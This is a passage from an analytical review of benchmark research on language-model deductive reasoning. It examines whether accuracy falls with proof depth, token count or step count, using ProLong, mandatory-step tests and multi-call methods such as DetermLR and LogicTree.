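Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, counted both reasoning steps and thinking tokens in seven openly available reasoning models. They used mathematics problems, not deductive tests. Models that took more steps on average were more accurate on two sets of competition problems, AIME24 and AMC23, but on another set, MATH, accuracy fell as the number of thinking tokens rose past a certain point.

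They attribute this to reasoning models doing a lot of rechecking inside individual steps, so a response can have few steps and many tokens. They illustrate this with a problem that R1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, solved twice. Without worked examples in the prompt, it wrote 1,088 thinking tokens in 15 steps. It reached the correct answer, 55, about midway and then repeatedly rechecked it. With worked examples, it wrote 420 tokens in 12 steps, which is 61% fewer tokens but only 20% fewer steps.

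This gap comes partly from how Ge and colleagues counted steps. They had another model, Llama 3.1 8B, read each response and count the distinct steps. Its instructions include a sample solution that does two calculations and then repeats both, and they give the correct count as two. So rechecking a result adds tokens but is not supposed to add steps. The count also depends on how well a fairly small model can follow long responses, which could run to 32,768 tokens on the competition problems.

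The two findings also rest on different comparisons. The one about steps compares the averages of different models, while the one about tokens compares responses from the same model. These two kinds of comparison can give opposite results even when the unit is the same. When Ge and colleagues grouped responses by number of steps on two easier sets, GSM8K and ASDiv, accuracy peaked at about two or three steps and then declined, much as it did with tokens on MATH. Rechecking inside steps plausibly explains part of the disagreement, but the difference in comparisons may also explain some of it.

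Ge and colleagues also counted phrases such as "wait" and "let me double-check". Without worked examples, R1-32B averaged 414 of them per AIME24 problem. An average that high probably includes responses in which the model got stuck in a loop, and all of that text is counted as reasoning when steps are measured in tokens.

### Hidden reasoning

Counting written steps requires access to the text. He and Roy compared LogicTree's accuracy with that of OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, but left both models out of their step counts because the intermediate steps are not observable. Their plot of accuracy against steps therefore omits the two models trained to reason at length. The DetermLR rule would not have given a useful count for them, because it would count each answer as 1 step regardless of how much hidden reasoning came before it.

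Outsiders can see only a token total and a summary of the reasoning from OpenAI's reasoning models. The total is enough to compare how much two models write, as Lin and colleagues did with o1, but it doesn't give the number of steps, since 3,000 tokens could contain thirty inferences or three inferences that the model rechecked ten times each.

A summary doesn't reliably show how many steps a model used, because it can merge several inferences into one sentence or leave out failed branches. Ge and colleagues could count steps, tokens and rechecks separately because the models they tested show their full reasoning. Their results may not carry over to models with hidden reasoning, because outside researchers can't make the same counts for those models.

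## Does accuracy fall when problems require more steps?

Accuracy usually falls for a given model when only the problems change, but how steeply it falls varies a great deal between experiments. In 2026, one group found that most of the reasoning models it tested scored close to chance beyond ten layers of inference. Another found a model that made no mistakes on proofs with up to 20 mandatory steps, meaning steps that occur in every proof. The two groups' problems differ in size, text length and wording, and their scores mean different things.

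### Results up to 2025

In 2023, Belcak and colleagues gave models yes-or-no questions that required up to three inferences. The models they could run themselves, with up to 66 billion parameters, all stayed within seven points of 50% when the prompt contained no worked examples. Their accuracy hardly changed with depth because it was already close to chance. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 "da Vinci", got 76% right when the answer was among the stated facts, 67% on questions needing up to one inference, and 62% on questions needing up to three.

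*DEDUCE* (Pandey, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same decline in grade-school word problems. It changed the numbers in each problem so that a model could not recall the answer, supplied the first few correct steps, and checked whether the model got the right value a set number of steps later. Across six models, the share of right values fell by 15% to 30% as that distance grew from one step to five, while the number of steps supplied made little difference. With the original numbers, every model was right at every distance, which the paper attributes to memorization.

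Most of the errors in the altered problems were arithmetic mistakes that carried over into later steps, so this experiment tests calculation at least as much as deduction. We should expect some decline in accuracy as solutions get longer. Later values depend on earlier ones, so a model with a fixed chance of error at each step will be wrong more often by the end.

### ProLong

Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, built a test called ProLong with proofs up to 22 layers deep, compared with five in ProofWriter. They wrote the problems in Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and if-then rules. The problems use meaningless letters, but the paper includes a readable version of one with depth 4:

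- An employee may access a system if the system has approved the employee and the employee has completed security training.
- A system has approved an employee if it is on the authorized list and the employee has verified status.
- An employee has verified status after passing a background check.
- An employee passes the background check by confirming their identity.

The three facts are that the HR portal is on the authorized list, Alice has completed the training, and Alice has confirmed her identity. To decide whether Alice may access the portal, the solver has to find all three and apply all four rules.

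Every conclusion in ProLong has exactly one rule leading to it, so a solver that works by applying rules to facts has only one proof to find and never needs to backtrack. The generator made 100 programs for each even depth from 0 to 22 and wrote two questions per program, one provable and one not, which gives 2,400 problems. For the unprovable question, it copied the facts for different objects and changed one so that the proof fails. It then shuffled all the rules and facts. A standard Prolog interpreter solves even the largest program in about half a second.

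Most of these proofs branch, although Al-Negheimish and colleagues describe them as simple chains. A typical rule has two conditions, and the solver has to establish both, so the proof grows much faster than its depth. The median program has 9 rules at depth 4, 95 at depth 10 and about 2,400 at depth 22, and the solver needs each rule once.

The tests covered eight reasoning models released between February and April 2026, with reasoning effort set to high where a model offered that choice. All eight were nearly perfect on shallow problems, and most were close to the 50% chance level beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with GPT-5.5 through depth 12, dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16, and ended near chance. GPT-5.5 remained accurate until depth 16 and still got 67% right at depth 20, where the median program has 1,820 rules and runs to about 46,000 tokens. With 200 problems at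 each depth, that score is clearly above chance. An earlier abstract for the same benchmark, by Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim, in *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*, made the stronger claim that all the models failed to beat chance as depth grew.

### How the models failed

Half of the questions at every depth are provable, but as depth grew most models increasingly answered "unprovable". By depths 16 to 18, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 mostly gave this answer. GPT-5.5 shifted the same way, but less. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable questions and got 91 of the 100 unprovable ones right, so its accuracy was 47%, lower than the 50% it would have scored by always answering "unprovable".

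Two smaller models, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-4B, often failed in another way, by reaching their limit of about 82,000 output tokens before giving an answer. This happened even at depth 10, where the problem itself takes up only about 2,500 tokens. Al-Negheimish and colleagues acknowledge that a larger budget might raise accuracy, especially on deep problems. Token limits probably mattered less for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini, which could have used 64,000 output tokens but averaged under 20,000 at every depth. At depth 22 that is about eight tokens for each rule, too few to write out the whole proof.

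A model can also answer "unprovable" correctly for the wrong reason. Al-Negheimish and colleagues checked whether GPT-5.5 had found the spoiled fact in the 84 unprovable questions it got right at depth 22. It cited that fact in 34 answers, blamed other facts that were provable in 21, gave a vague or incomplete argument in 15, and gave no reasoning in 14. DeepSeek-V4-Pro mentioned the missing fact in only 11% of its correct "unprovable" answers.

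The evidence for GPT-5.5 is weaker than that for DeepSeek-V4-Pro because OpenAI releases only a summary of the model's reasoning. GPT-5.5 may have found the missing fact in some cases where the summary omits it. The researchers also used GPT-5.5 to sort the explanations and checked 10% of the problems by hand. But the 21 cases in which it blamed provable facts are hard to explain as omissions from the summary, and they suggest that accuracy on unprovable questions overstates how well the models reasoned.

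Models do not drift toward "no" on every test. *HOLogicBench* (2026), which covers logic that can make statements about properties as well as individuals, found that accuracy generally fell with depth. In a task about legal liability, however, accuracy rose with depth overall, although it fell for cases whose correct answer was "no liability" and rose for the others.

### Is it the depth or the length of the text?

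Deeper ProLong problems are also longer, so accuracy might fall because the model has to read more. Depth and text length are so closely correlated in the original data (0.97, where 1 is a perfect correlation) that a statistical model cannot reliably separate their effects. To control for length, Al-Negheimish and colleagues generated 50 programs of depth 10 and asked questions of different depths about each one, so that a model read the same program for shallow and deep questions. They gave these 600 problems to four of the open-weight models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-4B.

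| Depth | Median rules | Median tokens | Accuracy, original programs | Accuracy, same programs at every depth (2,604 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 133 | 0.991 | 0.855 |
| 2 | 3 | 197 | 0.991 | 0.833 |
| 4 | 9 | 351 | 0.978 | 0.773 |
| 6 | 23 | 690 | 0.895 | 0.765 |
| 8 | 51 | 1,329 | 0.843 | 0.747 |
| 10 | 95 | 2,543 | 0.698 | 0.683 |

Both accuracy columns are averages over the four models, and the rule and token counts in the second and third columns describe the original programs. At depth 0 the model only has to check whether a fact is in the program, which requires no inference. Lengthening the program from 133 to 2,604 tokens lowered accuracy on that task by 14 points. With the text held constant, accuracy fell another 17 points between depths 0 and 10. Length and depth therefore both affect accuracy, and Al-Negheimish and colleagues estimate that the two effects are similar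 in size.

The control holds the amount of text constant but doesn't separate depth from proof size, since a deeper question about the same program still requires more rule applications. It also turns much of the program into distractors for the shallow questions, which may partly explain why they became harder.

### Does each step carry the same risk of error?

A simple model of the decline assumes that a solver gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and guesses if any step fails. It completes all n steps with probability pⁿ, and half of its guesses on a balanced two-answer test are right. Its accuracy is therefore pⁿ + 0.5 × (1 − pⁿ) = 0.5 + 0.5 × pⁿ. Doubling a measured accuracy, subtracting 1 and taking the nth root gives the implied p.

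At depth 4, the four models averaged 0.9775 on the original programs. Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives 0.955, whose fourth root, p, is 0.989. At depth 10, accuracy was 0.6975, and the same calculation with a tenth root gives a p of 0.911. The two values would match if the risk per layer were constant. A p of 0.989 at every layer would have given an accuracy of about 0.95 at depth 10, compared with the measured 0.70.

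Counting rule applications as the steps, instead of layers, changes the picture:

| Depth | p per layer | p per rule application |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.991 | 0.994 |
| 4 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| 6 | 0.961 | 0.990 |
| 8 | 0.954 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.911 | 0.990 |

Between depths 4 and 10, the error rate per layer rises nearly eightfold, from 1.1% to 8.9%, but the error rate per rule application only about doubles, from 0.5% to 1.0%. Most of the apparent acceleration comes from growth in proof size. Holding the depth-4 error rate per rule application constant predicts an accuracy of about 0.81 at depth 10, which leaves 11 points of the drop unexplained. Longer text and unfinished runs could account for much of the rest. The depth-4 estimate is also rough because it is based on 18 wrong answers out of 800.

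Averaging over models of different ability can't explain why p falls. If each model had its own constant p, then as problems got deeper, the strongest models would account for a larger share of the right answers, and the p calculated from the average would rise.

On ProLong, the models mostly answered "unprovable" when they lost the proof, rather than guessing as assumed. A solver that answers "unprovable" after any failure gets provable questions right with probability pⁿ and unprovable ones right every time, so its average accuracy is still 0.5 + 0.5 × pⁿ. The difference is that its accuracy falls only on provable questions. This fits ProLong's results better, since accuracy there declined much more steeply on provable questions.

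The error rate per layer also rose with depth when models had to decide whether chains of equivalences connected two items. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports that the reasoning model's error rate rose from about 0.04% at depth 3 to 0.78% at depth 7. If the risk per layer had stayed constant, the rate at depth 7 would have been about 0.09%. DeepSeek-V3.2, answering without long reasoning, had an error rate of about 4% at depth 1, 58% at depth 2 and 85% at depth 3.

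### Problems in which every step is mandatory

Juran and colleagues tested models on 600 of the problems they had built so that every planted step is mandatory. These use a simple logic in which statements give properties of individuals ("Nora is happy", "all singers are tall") but not relations between them. The proofs have between 1 and 20 mandatory steps. The table gives accuracy on the 407 problems whose premises prove or disprove the conclusion:

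| Mandatory steps | 1–3 | 4–7 | 8–12 | 13 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, low effort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Number of problems | 29 | 73 | 139 | 166 |

Effort is a setting that controls how much a reasoning model writes before it answers. Raising it barely helped gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on the longest proofs. The model's mistakes resembled those in ProLong. It answered that the premises didn't settle the question, usually on the grounds that one was missing. In every such error that Juran and colleagues traced by hand, the premise was in the text.

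Problems with more mandatory steps also tend to have more premises, but text length doesn't explain the whole decline. Among problems with fewer than 15 premises, accuracy was 0.58 for proofs of up to 7 steps and 0.17 for proofs of 13 or more. In a statistical model of the high-effort results, the number of steps and the number of premises each predicted errors separately, with about equal weight.

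### Why the two tests seem to disagree

The accuracy of 0.10 isn't directly comparable with the much higher ProLong scores, because a model that answers "unknown" to everything scores 0 on the problems in the table and 50% on ProLong. All the models in Juran and colleagues' test correctly answered 97% to 99% of the unknown problems, so if half of the long problems had been unknown, gpt-oss-120b at low effort would have scored about 0.54. That is close to chance, as were most models' scores on deep ProLong problems.

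DeepSeek-V4-Flash's perfect score is also compatible with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's collapse on ProLong, because the proofs differ greatly in size. The longest proofs in Juran and colleagues' test have 20 steps. The median ProLong problem already has 23 rules at depth 6, where the four open models still averaged 0.895. The worst results come from programs with hundreds or thousands of rules. ProLong rules also relate pairs of objects and sometimes swap their order, so a solver has to track which object goes where. Nobody has given both tests to the same model, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributes to the gap in scores.

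Wording can affect accuracy even when the logic stays the same. On FLD×2, the random logic problems described earlier, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right on about 90% of the questions it answered, and gpt-oss-120b on 67%. Many of these problems express a general rule with "some" or "something", as in "something that is shadowed is unplanned", and the models often read it as a statement about one particular thing. Juran and colleagues took 161 problems that depend on such a rule and changed only the quantifier, from "something" to "everything". Accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.66 for gpt-oss-120b and from 0.58 to 0.63 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both gains are borderline given the number of problems, but the low accuracy on the original wording shows that a model that never failed on 20 clearly worded steps can fail often on shorter proofs with confusing wording.

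Branching may be another reason. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested 16 open models on single chains of if-then rules ("if A then B", "if B then C") with up to 128 links. Most models stayed near 100% accuracy at every length. A 128-link chain requires more rule applications than the median ProLong problem at depth 10, but it has no branches to track.

However, the right answer to all of these chain problems is "True", so a model could score 100% without following the chain. A shortcut is more plausible for the models without reasoning training, because their output allowance was enough for a label but not for a long derivation. When the researchers added a premise that contradicted the chain, these models almost never gave the expected answer, "Indeterminate". They may have followed the chain and missed the contradiction, or answered "True" by default.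 Islam and colleagues also left runs that hit the token limit out of their accuracy figures, although such failures were common for the Qwen3.5 models in ProLong.

### Gradual decline or sudden collapse?

Depth is only one way to measure difficulty. *Logical Phase Transitions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a problem's logical operators and reasoning steps into a single score. Each "and" or "or" adds 1, each "not", "all" or "some" adds 2, each "if" adds 3, and each "either … or … but not both" adds 3.5. Each reasoning step adds 2, and the score is the square root of the total. The Ines problem takes three steps and has four general rules, each with one "all" and one "if". Counting the operators in its premises gives a score of √(8 + 12 + 6), or about 5.1.

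They sorted problems into nine groups by this score and tested 16 models, most of them from 2025 or earlier. As the score rose, accuracy fell toward one third, the chance level for three labels. GPT-4.1 mini fell from 95% in the easiest group to 44% in the hardest, and DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 95% to 47%. Accuracy also fell with the score among problems with similar numbers of premises, from 78% to 50% for those with about 14 to 17.

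Zhang and colleagues compare the decline to water freezing, with accuracy holding steady and then collapsing at a critical level. Some of their curves fit that description, such as Qwen3-14B's, which dropped from 70% to 46% between two neighbouring groups. But GPT-4.1 mini's decline looks more gradual. Its accuracy fell across almost the whole range and never by more than 13 points from one group to the next.

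The score also needs care, because the researchers searched for the weights that best predicted accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy is −0.39 before they take the square root, only slightly stronger than the −0.37 for the number of reasoning steps alone. The step counts may also be inflated, because the researchers built their problems with an extension of the ProverQA generator, whose hard problems often have shorter solutions than the published ones.

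### Newer models and tools

The newest models in ProLong date from April 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones, so the depths at which the eight models failed are not a limit on what language models can do.

The results are also for models working without tools. Al-Negheimish and colleagues' prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, and their paper mentions no tools. A model that could run code could pass a ProLong problem to a Prolog interpreter and get the answer in half a second.

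Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, measured the effect of tools on a different task, in which a model reconstructs a hidden logical formula one term at a time from examples of its inputs and outputs. At each depth, the researchers gave the model all the correct earlier terms and asked only for the next one. Without tools, the chance of finding it collapsed as the number of earlier terms grew, and it collapsed sooner for smaller models. When the models could write and run code, neither small nor leading models showed this collapse.

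Earlier mistakes can't explain that collapse, because the earlier terms were always right. Each new term takes more work than the last, since the model has to cancel out the effect of every earlier term to isolate the new one. The task is to infer a formula from data, not to judge whether a conclusion follows from premises, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to deductive tests.

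## Do methods that use many model calls gain accuracy from more calls or fewer?

Among programs that split one deduction into many calls to a language model, accuracy does not consistently rise or fall with the average number of calls, though most of these programs solve more problems than a single chain of thought does. Sun and colleagues report that their method, DetermLR, is the most accurate and uses the fewest steps, whereas He and Roy report that LogicTree is the most accurate because it reasons for longer than its strongest rival. In both papers, however, the changes that helped most either cut wasted steps or let later steps build on earlier ones.

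### How the methods divide the work

*Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) introduced the oldest of the six methods. In one call, the model reads the premises and the question and picks the statements to combine. In another, it sees only those statements and draws a conclusion, which the program adds to the premises. The program repeats both calls for a fixed number of rounds and takes the last conclusion as the answer. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model often outscored a 280-billion-parameter model that answered in a single call.

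Selection-Inference works forward from the premises, whereas Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022) argue in *LAMBADA* for working backward from the question. To decide whether Ines is a chess player, LAMBADA first looks for that statement among the facts. It finds nothing, so it picks the rule that ends in "is a chess player" and checks whether Ines is a tea drinker. After two more rounds it reaches "Ines is a glassblower", which is a fact. It never checks anything about cycling. Separate model calls check the facts, pick the rules, break a goal into smaller goals, and decide whether a rule's conclusion affirms or denies the goal. A depth limit ends the search.

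*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) keeps several partial solutions open. The model proposes next steps and judges how promising each resulting partial solution is, and a search procedure decides which one to extend and when to go back. Its original tasks were the Game of 24, small crosswords and creative writing, and other teams adapted it to deduction. In Cumulative Reasoning, described earlier, statements that pass the verifier join a shared pool, and later proposals can draw on any of them.

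Zhang and colleagues, who designed Cumulative Reasoning, give a mathematical argument for checking each step separately. Suppose a problem takes two steps and the model gets each right half the time. A complete attempt then succeeds with probability 1/4, and at least one of five attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (3/4)⁵, or 76%. If a checker instead confirms each step before the model moves on, and the model has five tries at each, the chance of success is (1 − (1/2)⁵)², or 94%. The model writes at most ten steps either way, but with the checker it never builds on a wrong one.

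The argument relies on a nearly perfect checker. A theorem prover might be accurate enough, but a language model usually isn't. The argument also overstates how well the five complete attempts would do, because someone would still have to recognize the right one.

### DetermLR on the Ines problem

DetermLR sorts premises into "determinate" ones, which are plain statements related to the question, and "indeterminate" ones, such as rules. It then tries to turn the rules into more plain statements. For the question of whether Ines is a chess player, a round goes like this:

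1. The model classifies "Ines is a glassblower" as determinate and the four general rules as indeterminate.
2. It picks the determinate premise closest to the question as a starting point and scores how well each other premise combines with it. The prompt awards 0.25 for a shared noun and another 0.25 if the starting point satisfies a rule's condition. "Every glassblower is a night owl" gets 0.5, and the other rules get nothing.
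3. It combines the starting point with the premises that scored above 0.25 and derives "Ines is a night owl".
4. It runs its checks for validity, usefulness and repetition.
5. The program stores the attempt in a memory, whether it passed or failed, and shows this history to the model in later rounds.

In the next round the model can derive "Ines is a tea drinker" or "Ines is a cyclist". The statement about cycling is valid and new, so only the usefulness check can reject it. Once the program has collected enough new statements, the model answers the question in a final call, using the premises, the new statements and the history.

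### LogicTree on a problem with a branch

LogicTree leaves less of the planning to the model. An ordinary search algorithm decides what to try next, and each model call does one small job. In the longer version of the Ines problem, which asks whether she is a prizewinner, the search can begin with the 12 calls counted earlier if every call returns the right result. Those calls derive in turn that Ines is a night owl, a cyclist, a tea drinker and a chess player.

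The branch then takes five more calls. The first picks the prizewinner rule, but the second can't apply it because the rule also requires a cyclist. The third searches everything derived so far and finds "Ines is a cyclist". The fourth completes the derivation, and the fifth confirms the match.

That makes 17 calls for a proof with five rule applications. If the program derives "tea drinker" before "cyclist", it follows the cycling branch first, gets stuck because it hasn't yet shown that Ines plays chess, and uses at least three more calls.

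The store of derived statements, which He and Roy call the fact repository, makes the last step possible. The fact about cycling lies on a different branch from the fact about chess, so a search that discarded the statements from finished branches could not complete that step. The program also drops any branch that produces a statement already in the store. If it runs out of branches or reaches its limit of 80 steps, it answers "unknown".

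### The two headlines

Sun and colleagues' figures below come from 600 ProofWriter problems. He and Roy's are averages over 1,790 problems from five test sets, including ProofWriter. Step counts are comparable only within a paper.

| Method | Answers right, GPT-4 (Sun and colleagues) | Steps | Proofs right, GPT-4o (He and Roy) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 67.41% | 1 | 72.0% | 4.4 |
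| Selection-Inference | 70.67% | 17.46 | 70.4% | 17.0 |
| LAMBADA | 72.00% | 15.04 | 81.6% | 21.5 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 70.33% | 24.57 | 83.1% | 15.7 |
| Cumulative Reasoning | 71.67% | 16.76 | 75.5% | 24.6 |
| DetermLR | 79.17% | 14.63 | not tested | not tested |
| LogicTree | not tested | not tested | 95.6% | 20.3 |

Sun and colleagues' result supports "fewer steps, more accuracy" only because of DetermLR. The other four methods that make many calls take from 15 to nearly 25 steps, but their accuracies differ by at most 1.7 points, or ten problems. On the ordering puzzles in LogicalDeduction, LAMBADA scored 78.00% with 67 steps and Cumulative Reasoning scored 78.33% with 17.

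He and Roy's result supports the idea that more steps bring more accuracy only in some comparisons. LogicTree took 4.6 more steps than Tree of Thoughts, but it took fewer than LAMBADA and Cumulative Reasoning and was much more accurate than both. Across the five methods in their comparison that make many calls, the correlation between steps and accuracy is 0.02, which is practically zero. The two papers both report that their new method was more accurate than Cumulative Reasoning and took fewer steps.

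The papers also score success differently. Sun and colleagues score only the final answer, so a correct guess counts. He and Roy checked the reasoning by hand and counted a problem as solved only if every step in the chain that settles the question was valid. This stricter scoring should lower the accuracy of a method that reaches correct labels through bad reasoning. On ProofWriter, Tree of Thoughts beat chain of thought by 3 points in Sun and colleagues' test and by 17.5 in He and Roy's. The scoring may account for part of that difference, but the models and the versions of Tree of Thoughts also differ.

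Each team ran its rivals' methods itself, and each team's own method did best. The appendix to Cumulative Reasoning reprints Sun and colleagues' measurements on the deductive test sets, without the row for DetermLR, so it isn't an independent check.

The number of model calls a method makes can depend heavily on its implementation. Kazemi and colleagues found that LAMBADA made 11.8 times fewer calls than Selection-Inference on ProofWriter's deepest problems, but in He and Roy's test on ProofWriter, the two made almost the same number, 19.6 and 19.4. Kazemi and colleagues ran Selection-Inference for five rounds. At two calls per round, it would have made ten calls, which is at most ten times as many as LAMBADA, since LAMBADA must make at least one. Their version must therefore make more than two calls per round, probably because the original design has the model score every premise separately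 before selecting any. He and Roy's version selects premises in one call.

### What happens when one part is removed

Comparisons between whole methods change many things at once. An ablation removes one part of a method and leaves the rest alone, so it gives a better idea of the cause. These are the ProofWriter results:

| Version | Accuracy | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| DetermLR, complete | 79.17% | 14.63 |
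| DetermLR without sorting premises | 71.50% | 16.58 |
| DetermLR without scoring premises | 72.32% | 17.21 |
| DetermLR without memory | 68.33% | 14.79 |
| LogicTree, complete | 97.0% | 23.5 |
| LogicTree with the model ranking premises | 94.8% | 30.6 |
| LogicTree without ranking | 91.7% | 47.0 |
| LogicTree without the fact repository | 90.0% | not reported |

Choosing better premises improved accuracy and saved steps in both methods. LogicTree ranks facts and rules higher when they share subjects and predicates with the rest of the problem. Without this ranking, the program explores in random order, takes twice as many steps and gets fewer proofs right. The same happened on the ablation's two other test sets. He and Roy attribute the lost accuracy to the longer search, since each extra call can introduce an error.

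Memory improved DetermLR's accuracy with almost no change in the number of steps. When Sun and colleagues removed it, accuracy on ProofWriter fell by nearly 11 points, while the average number of steps rose only from 14.63 to 14.79. Removing LogicTree's repository also lowered GPT-4o's accuracy, by between 4 and 11 points on each of the five test sets.

Making fewer calls can also lower accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues removed the verifier from Cumulative Reasoning, which saves calls, GPT-3.5's accuracy on 534 FOLIO problems fell from 73.03% to 64.23%, about the same as an ordinary chain of thought (64.61%). The verifier seems to matter mainly because the method proposes statements from randomly chosen premises. When they also removed the random choice, accuracy rose to 67.23%, but a 3-point gap on 534 problems could be chance.

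### Are useful inferences what counts?

These results may be compatible if accuracy depends on how many useful, non-repeated inferences a method makes, and little on the total number of steps. There is good evidence that methods waste steps. Kazemi and colleagues looked at ProofWriter problems for which a proof existed but Selection-Inference answered "unknown". All five of its inferences were different in only 29% of these problems, and in 7% it drew the same conclusion five times. They also found that its later inferences succeeded less often than its earlier ones, because the growing list of statements made it harder to pick the right combination.

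In a hand check of 100 ProofWriter problems, He and Roy found the same weakness. Selection-Inference and Cumulative Reasoning begin each round from the whole list of statements instead of the latest result, so they often repeat themselves or combine premises from which nothing follows.

Sun and colleagues report how many steps each method needed per useful new statement. On ProofWriter this was 4.91 for Tree of Thoughts, 3.35 for Cumulative Reasoning and 2.17 for DetermLR. Dividing a method's total steps by this figure gives the number of useful statements it collected per problem. On both ProofWriter and LogicalDeduction, the result is 5.0 for Tree of Thoughts, Cumulative Reasoning, and the versions of DetermLR without sorting or without scoring. For the same methods, it is 4.0 on both FOLIO and LogiQA, a set of questions from China's civil service exam.

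Such regular results suggest that these runs stopped after collecting a fixed number of statements. Sun and colleagues describe such a target, which they set at four for DetermLR. If the runs did stop this way, a low step count in their table mostly means that few attempts failed, not that the method drew fewer conclusions. On ProofWriter, DetermLR collected more useful statements than the other methods, about 6.7 per problem, in fewer steps.

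This supports the idea that useful inferences matter more than the total number, but accuracy doesn't always rise with the number of useful inferences. DetermLR without its memory collected about 6.6 useful statements per problem, nearly as many as the complete method, yet it was the least accurate method in the ProofWriter comparison apart from those that make a single pass. Cumulative Reasoning was more accurate but collected only 5.0.

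A count of new statements therefore leaves something out, most likely whether the statements connect. Five one-step conclusions about different animals don't help with a question that needs a chain of five steps. The complete DetermLR shows the model how it reached each earlier result and which attempts failed, and this may help it extend a chain it has already begun. Sun and colleagues didn't test that explanation directly, but the fact repository is consistent with it, because in the prizewinner example it mainly brings together results from separate branches.

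### Giving one method more room

On the Game of 24, accuracy rose when the same method searched more. Tree of Thoughts solved 45% of puzzles when it kept one candidate at each step and 74% when it kept five. Cumulative Reasoning improved from 84% to 98% as its search widened and the average number of states it visited rose from 11.68 to 14.86. Even its widest search visited far fewer states than the 61.72 that Zhang and colleagues list for Tree of Thoughts.

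Cumulative Reasoning is more accurate than the other method on this puzzle and searches less, but widening the search makes either method more accurate. These results are compatible because Cumulative Reasoning makes better use of each state, and both methods benefit from more states.

The accuracy gained from more calls levels off. Sun and colleagues varied the number of new statements that DetermLR had to collect. Accuracy rose at first, but past a certain point the extra rounds added many steps and very little accuracy. They chose four statements because it was close to that point.

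### Early stopping

Most of these programs stop as soon as they find an answer, so their average step count partly reflects how often they succeed. Suppose a method takes 12 calls when it finds a proof and runs to a limit of 80 when it doesn't. If it succeeds on 95% of problems, it averages 0.95 × 12 + 0.05 × 80 = 15.4 calls. If it succeeds on 80%, it averages 25.6. The more accurate version has a lower average only because it reaches the limit less often, but a reader could mistake this for evidence that short searches improve accuracy.

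This effect can't explain most of the reduction in steps that ranking gave LogicTree. Without ranking, 8.3% of the ProofWriter problems failed. Even if every failed run had used all 80 steps, those runs would account for only 6.6 of the 47.0 steps in the average, and the solved problems would still have averaged 44. With ranking, the solved problems averaged at most about 24 steps, so ranking made successful searches much shorter.

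Limits affect the other averages too. He and Roy allowed Selection-Inference ten rounds, or 20 calls, and it averaged between 18.5 and 21.6 calls on ProofWriter, depending on the model. Most runs probably used all the allowed calls, so the average reflects the limit more than the problems.

Weaker models don't always take more steps. In LogicTree, GPT-4o-mini averaged 17.6 steps and got 75.7% of proofs right, while GPT-4o averaged 20.3 and got 95.6%. A weaker model that misses a relevant rule can run out of branches and answer "unknown" early. In DetermLR, however, the stronger model, GPT-4, took fewer steps on ProofWriter than GPT-3.5 (14.63 versus 16.52).

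Questions whose correct answer is "unknown" also complicate the averages, because LogicTree can't stop early on them and gives the right label even if its search goes wrong. These questions have no proof to check, so He and Roy's stricter scoring is less able to rule out lucky answers.

### Do these methods still help reasoning models?

He and Roy compared LogicTree with two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-mini from September 2024 and o3-mini from January 2025. LogicTree with GPT-4o was 11.1 points more accurate than o1-mini and 7.6 points more accurate than o3-mini. With a single response, o3-mini scored about 88%, higher than GPT-4o with any method in the table other than LogicTree. Both reasoning models were also more accurate than LogicTree with GPT-4o-mini.

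The comparison is between LogicTree using an ordinary model and a reasoning model working alone. He and Roy didn't run LogicTree with a reasoning model, so the results don't show what the method would add to one. They also gave the reasoning models short instructions without worked examples, as OpenAI recommends, while every LogicTree call included examples.

Methods that use many calls may gain less accuracy with stronger models. On ProofWriter, DetermLR's advantage over a chain of thought was 24 points with GPT-3.5 and 12 with GPT-4. Cumulative Reasoning's advantage on FOLIO was 8 points with GPT-3.5 and 3 with GPT-4. Yao and colleagues expected this because search may be unnecessary where a model already does well. A simple version of their method raised GPT-4 from 86% to 90% on grade-school mathematics and from 82% to 83% on a set of commonsense questions. Kazemi and colleagues argued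 that the right size for each call depends on the model, and that stronger models could handle larger pieces of a problem. LogicTree is the exception so far, since its advantage over a chain of thought was about as large with GPT-4o (23.6 points) as with GPT-4o-mini (24.5).

As of 2026, the test sets in these papers leave little room to improve accuracy. ProofWriter's deepest questions need about five steps, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash made no mistakes on clearly worded proofs with up to 20 mandatory steps. A method that searches systematically has more room to improve accuracy on problems like those in ProLong, where most reasoning models fell to chance beyond depth 10.

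But such problems would need many more calls than the 80 that He and Roy allow LogicTree. The median ProLong program at depth 10 has 95 rules, and a proof uses all of them. LogicTree makes at least two calls per rule, one to apply it and one to compare the result with the question, so it would need at least 190 calls, plus more to select premises.

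## Do models that write more reach deeper conclusions?

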